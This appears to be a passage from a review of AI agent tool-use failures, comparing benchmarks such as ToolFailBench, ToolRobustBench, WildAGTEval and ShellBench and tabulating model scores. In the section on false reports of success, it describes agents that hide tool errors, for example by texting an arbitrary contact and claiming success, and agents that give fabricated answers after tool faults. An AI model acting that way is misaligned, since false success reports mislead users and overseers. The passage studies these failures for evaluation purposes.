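The trajectory is enough to identify most of these errors. It shows whether the agent searched, which filter it used and which records it opened, and someone can compare the records with the real hotels. But an agent that ignores a result and one that reasons wrongly can make the same calls. The model's written reasoning may help, though it may not accurately describe how the model chose. The most common error on FuncBenchGen, using a value the agent hasn't obtained, is similarly ambiguous.

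Rerunning the task with one thing changed gives better evidence. If the prompt contains correct records for all the hotels and the agent now reliably books A, its original mistake was probably in getting the data. If it still books B, the search can't explain the error in the rerun.

Malformed calls are a less likely cause of failure. Only 2.1% of the failed calls in ParamBench's audit violated the schema, and in COMPASS fewer than 2% of GPT-5's calls produced an error.

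### Skipped calls and ignored results

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) uses 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate to try to separate some of these causes. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from the one the model is likely to remember. For example, a model might remember a share price of $180 while the tool returns $312. An answer of $180 then suggests the model didn't use the result. The other 250 are control tasks, which the model should answer without a tool.

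Each task has two steps. The model first decides whether to make a call. If it makes a valid one, the software returns the prepared value, and the model then has to answer without further calls. A rule-based program and two language models label each run, and the majority decides. These are the percentages for seven of the 19 models:

| Model | Used the result correctly | No valid call | Ignored the result | Added invented data | Called a tool in a control task |
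|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 12.1 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |
| Average of all 19 | 75.0 | 19.3 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 9.5 |

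On average, 77% of the failures in tasks that need a tool come from a missing call. Only Llama 3.1 8B ignored results more often than it failed to make a call.

A missing call doesn't always mean the model chose not to make one. Llama 3.1 8B called a tool in 98% of the control tasks, so reluctance to use tools is unlikely to explain why it made no valid call in 21% of the other tasks. In some of those tasks, it may have made a call that the software couldn't run. Soni left Mistral 7B out of the ranking because it made no valid calls, which may have been partly due to the program that extracts calls from the model's text.

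The figures for invented data also understate how often models make up values, because a model that does so without calling a tool is counted as having skipped the call. GLM-4-9B, another model left out of the ranking, sometimes cited a tool it had never called and gave a plausible value.

Models ignored tool results most often in finance. Excluding the two Llama models, the rule-based program found a median rate of 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices may compete with the returned ones. But the three labellers also agreed least about finance, with a kappa of 0.51, so the program may have rejected some correct answers because of their wording.

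ToolFailBench's tasks can show that a model skipped a call or ignored a result, but they hardly test filtering, conditions or comparisons, because a single call returns the answer. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark and still book hotel B because it failed to filter for breakfast.

### Finding the first stage that failed

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) starts with tasks that models can nearly always do and then disturbs one stage at a time. Seven models attempted tasks with 16 simulated tools, whose correct results are fixed.

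| What the researchers disturbed | Example | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 97.9% | 92.7–100% |
| The tools' names and descriptions | An internal code replaces a readable name | 91.8% | 85.6–96.8% |
| The user's request | It contains distracting or conflicting details | 77.3% | 70.0–80.9% |
| The running of the tool | It times out or returns part of a result | 68.8% | 61.6–74.8% |
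| The content of the result | A field is missing, or a false candidate competes with the right one | 45.5% | 31.9–56.8% |

A program finds the first mistake in each failed run. It checks whether the model made a call, whether the call was well formed, whether it used the right tool, and whether the parameter values were right. If an earlier mistake could have caused the visible one, the program records the earlier one. For example, a model that picks the wrong tool because of an unclear name will usually fill in the wrong parameters too, but the program records this as a mistake in choosing the tool.

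When the request was perturbed, about 90% of failures came from choosing the wrong tool. This resembles the result in TRAJECT-Bench, where indirect wording hurt tool choice much more than parameter values. Scoring only the final values would have suggested a problem with the parameters.

Disturbed results caused the most failures, but some of these tasks may have been impossible. Models succeeded only 14.2% of the time when information was missing from the result. Zheng and colleagues had a person check 60 such cases, and the answer was at least partly recoverable in 68% of them, but in only 35% of the most heavily disturbed ones. They conclude that the failures don't come from systematically impossible tasks. This is reasonable for light disturbances, where the person could recover something in every case, but not for heavy ones. Recovering part of the answer may also not be enough to pass.

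The main finding holds without these tasks. Average success with disturbed results would then be about 56%, still the lowest in the table.

A failed run can also have several causes. Zheng and colleagues examined 98 failures and found that correcting the first failed stage alone would have fixed 71 of them. In another 22, the model had made several independent mistakes.

### Realistic tools and false reports of success

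Real tools are often badly documented and return unrequested content. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and three universities, introduces WildAGTEval, which adds eight such complications to 86 working functions. The complications include unusual formats, similar function names, advertisements in search results and system errors. In the main test, the model receives a correct history of earlier calls, so its earlier mistakes can't affect the result.

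Irrelevant results did the most damage. They lowered the average accuracy of ten models from 59.8% to 47.0%, a drop of 12.8 percentage points, or 21%. (The paper's figure of 27.3% comes from dividing the drop by the lower score.)

In one conversation, a user wants recipes that take under 20 minutes, and the agent correctly leaves out the sponsored ones. The user then asks for the fifth and seventh recipes on the agent's list, but the agent fetches two sponsored recipes. It had filtered the candidates correctly, so this looks more like a bookkeeping error in which it lost track of which IDs belonged to the recipes it had shown.

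Other failures come from overlooking the documentation. According to the instructions, a lamp must be on before its colour can change, but Claude Sonnet 4 left out the call to turn the lamp on in over 30% of the conversations that required it.

When a tool fails, an agent may hide the problem. One user of WildAGTEval's simulated assistant wanted to text the last person who had messaged him. The message tool returned an error with a hint that searching recent messages would work. The agent instead picked John Hill, the first name in the contacts, sent him a greeting and reported success.

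*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) measured how often agents make up answers when file systems, databases and other tools fail. Agents recovered correctly from faults 19% to 68% of the time, but 6% to 26% of the runs with a fault ended in a confident, made-up answer. Partial data led to made-up answers most often, in up to 38% of runs, while agents usually admitted failure when a tool refused a request outright. Agents that made up answers had typically accepted the faulty data before any retry.

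Many benchmarks don't distinguish these outcomes. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that a made-up answer and an honest report that the tool failed get the same score if both count as wrong. For the user in Lisbon, "I couldn't check whether breakfast is included" is much more useful than a false confirmation.

### A synthesis of 27 papers

*Beyond the Leaderboard*, the July 2026 review, collects more than 60 types of error from 27 papers and groups them into six clusters: tool calls and parameters, planning under constraints, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and faulty measurement. The clusters help locate where failures appear, but they combine different causes. For example, the review merges invented function names with wrong numbers of calls, though an agent that makes too few calls may simply have stopped early.

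The review's figure for GPT-4 on TravelPlanner matches the original paper. But the best result it gives for a system with added software, about 65%, comes from a 2024 paper and is well below TriFlow's 91.1%. Planning under constraints is difficult, but the review overstates how difficult TravelPlanner still is.

The review also cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's finding that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the runs tested. Results from newer models suggest the opposite.

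### Does reasoning before the call help?

If poor reasoning caused most failures, telling a model to reason first should prevent many of them. When2Tool tested a prompt that told six models to consider whether they needed a tool before acting. The results for two Llama models were much worse than without this instruction:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Reason first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 31.2% |
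| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 47.9% |

According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, these models described the calls they meant to make but never produced valid ones. Their internal activations still indicated which tasks needed a tool. The drop in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of their reasoning. The models failed to turn their conclusions into calls, which the final score alone would not have shown.

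The instruction helped other models a little. When a prompt told Qwen3-14B to use tools sparingly, the model lost 14.9 points of accuracy on easy tasks for each call saved per task. Reasoning first cut that loss to 6.6 points, but on hard tasks, where the model needed the tools, the loss was still 34.7 points.

Reasoning about the wrong stage of a tool call doesn't help either. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-5.4 mini to think step by step about the parameters in 30 tasks with disturbed requests. It solved 21 with or without the instruction, which would be expected if most failures came from choosing the wrong tool. In 30 tasks with disturbed tool names, adding a readable name next to each obscure one raised the number it solved from 21 to 30.

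Training a model to reason is different from prompting it. WildAGTEval includes two models in versions with and without extended reasoning. The table shows their average accuracy over four of the complications:

| Model | Without complications | With complications | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.6% | 63.6% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 75.2% | 67.5% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 66.6% | 58.7% | 7.9 |
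| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 71.6% | 62.6% | 9.0 |

The reasoning versions scored about four or five points higher in both conditions, but the complications lowered both versions' scores by about the same amount. Reasoning seems to have made these models better at the tasks in general but not more robust to awkward tools. It did help somewhat with irrelevant results, which lowered Claude's accuracy by 9.6 points with reasoning and 14.3 without it.

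In late 2026, *ShellBench* ran 19 models at three levels of reasoning effort, and 18 did better at the highest level than at the lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 50.5% to 66.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 29.8% to 48.9%. The exception was Gemini 4 Carbon, which fell from 60.4% to 56.3%.

Three of the models, Hy4, Qwen 3.8 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, allow a cleaner comparison because each ran once with reasoning off and twice with it on, at two different settings. Turning reasoning on raised their scores by about 7 to 11 points. Scores at the two settings with reasoning on differed by at most 1.4 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

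Reasoning models aren't better at every part of tool use. On ToolFailBench, the reasoning model QwQ 32B made no valid call in 16.0% of the tasks that needed one, compared with 12.1% for the non-reasoning Qwen2.5 32B. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on SOPBench's healthcare tasks but did worse on ComplexFuncBench.

### Where the strongest models stand

Strong models have nearly solved ordinary single calls, as the 97.9% on ToolRobustBench's undisturbed tasks shows. The scores on three broader benchmarks vary much more:

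| Benchmark | Best score found | Model |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 83.6% | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| ShellBench, highest effort | 66.4% | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| τ³-bench, banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max |

MCP-Atlas is the closest to its ceiling. It tests models on real services that they reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Scale Labs, which built it, says it has 1,000 tasks and 220 tools, and that most tasks need three to six calls. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score in early 2026, at 62.3%. Scores have risen since then, which may be partly because Scale Labs introduced a better judge, retries after temporary tool errors and a limit of 100 calls instead of 20 turns in April.

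Small differences between the top scores mean little because the test setup can change a model's score by several points. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard*, which collects developers' figures, lists 83.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 83.3% for Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.2% in Anthropic's test setup but about 77.8% in the one used by Z.AI, a Chinese company.

Scale Labs' *MCP-Atlas* paper attributes most failures to inadequate tool use and poor understanding of the task. AI Paper Delta's summary of the paper puts tool-use failures at 56.7%, mainly cases where the model called no tool. That agrees with ToolFailBench, but the figure describes models from early 2026. Models that score above 80% may fail in different ways.

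Scores on the banking part of τ³-bench are still far below the maximum. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, three models score within a point of each other, including Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. An agent that never finds the relevant rule in the bank's documents gets the same score as one that finds it but applies it wrongly, so a score of 51% doesn't show whether the problem is search or reasoning.

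ShellBench shows more clearly what goes wrong. Each of its 100 everyday tasks comes with files such as emails, receipts and calendars, and an agent has to meet every criterion to pass. Across all effort levels, GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 62.5% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%.

In one task, much like the Lisbon hotel search, the agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. One restaurant is open according to an old listing, but an email shows that it has a private event that evening. Another has a free table only at a distant branch. The user also wants the agent to name the files that settle the budget and timing.

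Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts (98%), but only 220 attempts passed. In 518 attempts, the only fault was that the answer didn't name the required files. Without that requirement, 87% of attempts would have passed. Leaving out the files is a failure, since the user asked for them, but the agents could evidently filter the restaurants, so a low score on this task is poor evidence that an agent can't combine constraints.

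Vincent Koc, who led the project, similarly treats finding information, reasoning about it and keeping it in the final answer as separate abilities in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (2026). Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that omissions caused 51% of all failures, and that the agent had already collected the missing information in 87% of those cases. If so, about 44% of failures involved facts that the agent had but left out. The 87% figure needs more support, because the paper warns that the restaurant task's results can't show which files an agent read.

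Some failures also depend on the software around the model. ShellBench ran the models in five harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. For the five best models, the choice of harness typically changed a model's score by 9.6 points. The gap between the best and worst of these five in the same harness was typically slightly smaller, at 7.9 points.

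Repeated attempts suggest that many failures occur on tasks the model can sometimes complete. GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts in 75.1% of cases and all three in 48.8%. In the other 26.3%, it passed only once or twice, even though the task, harness and effort level stayed the same. Some of this variation may come from the judge, which graded each attempt only once.
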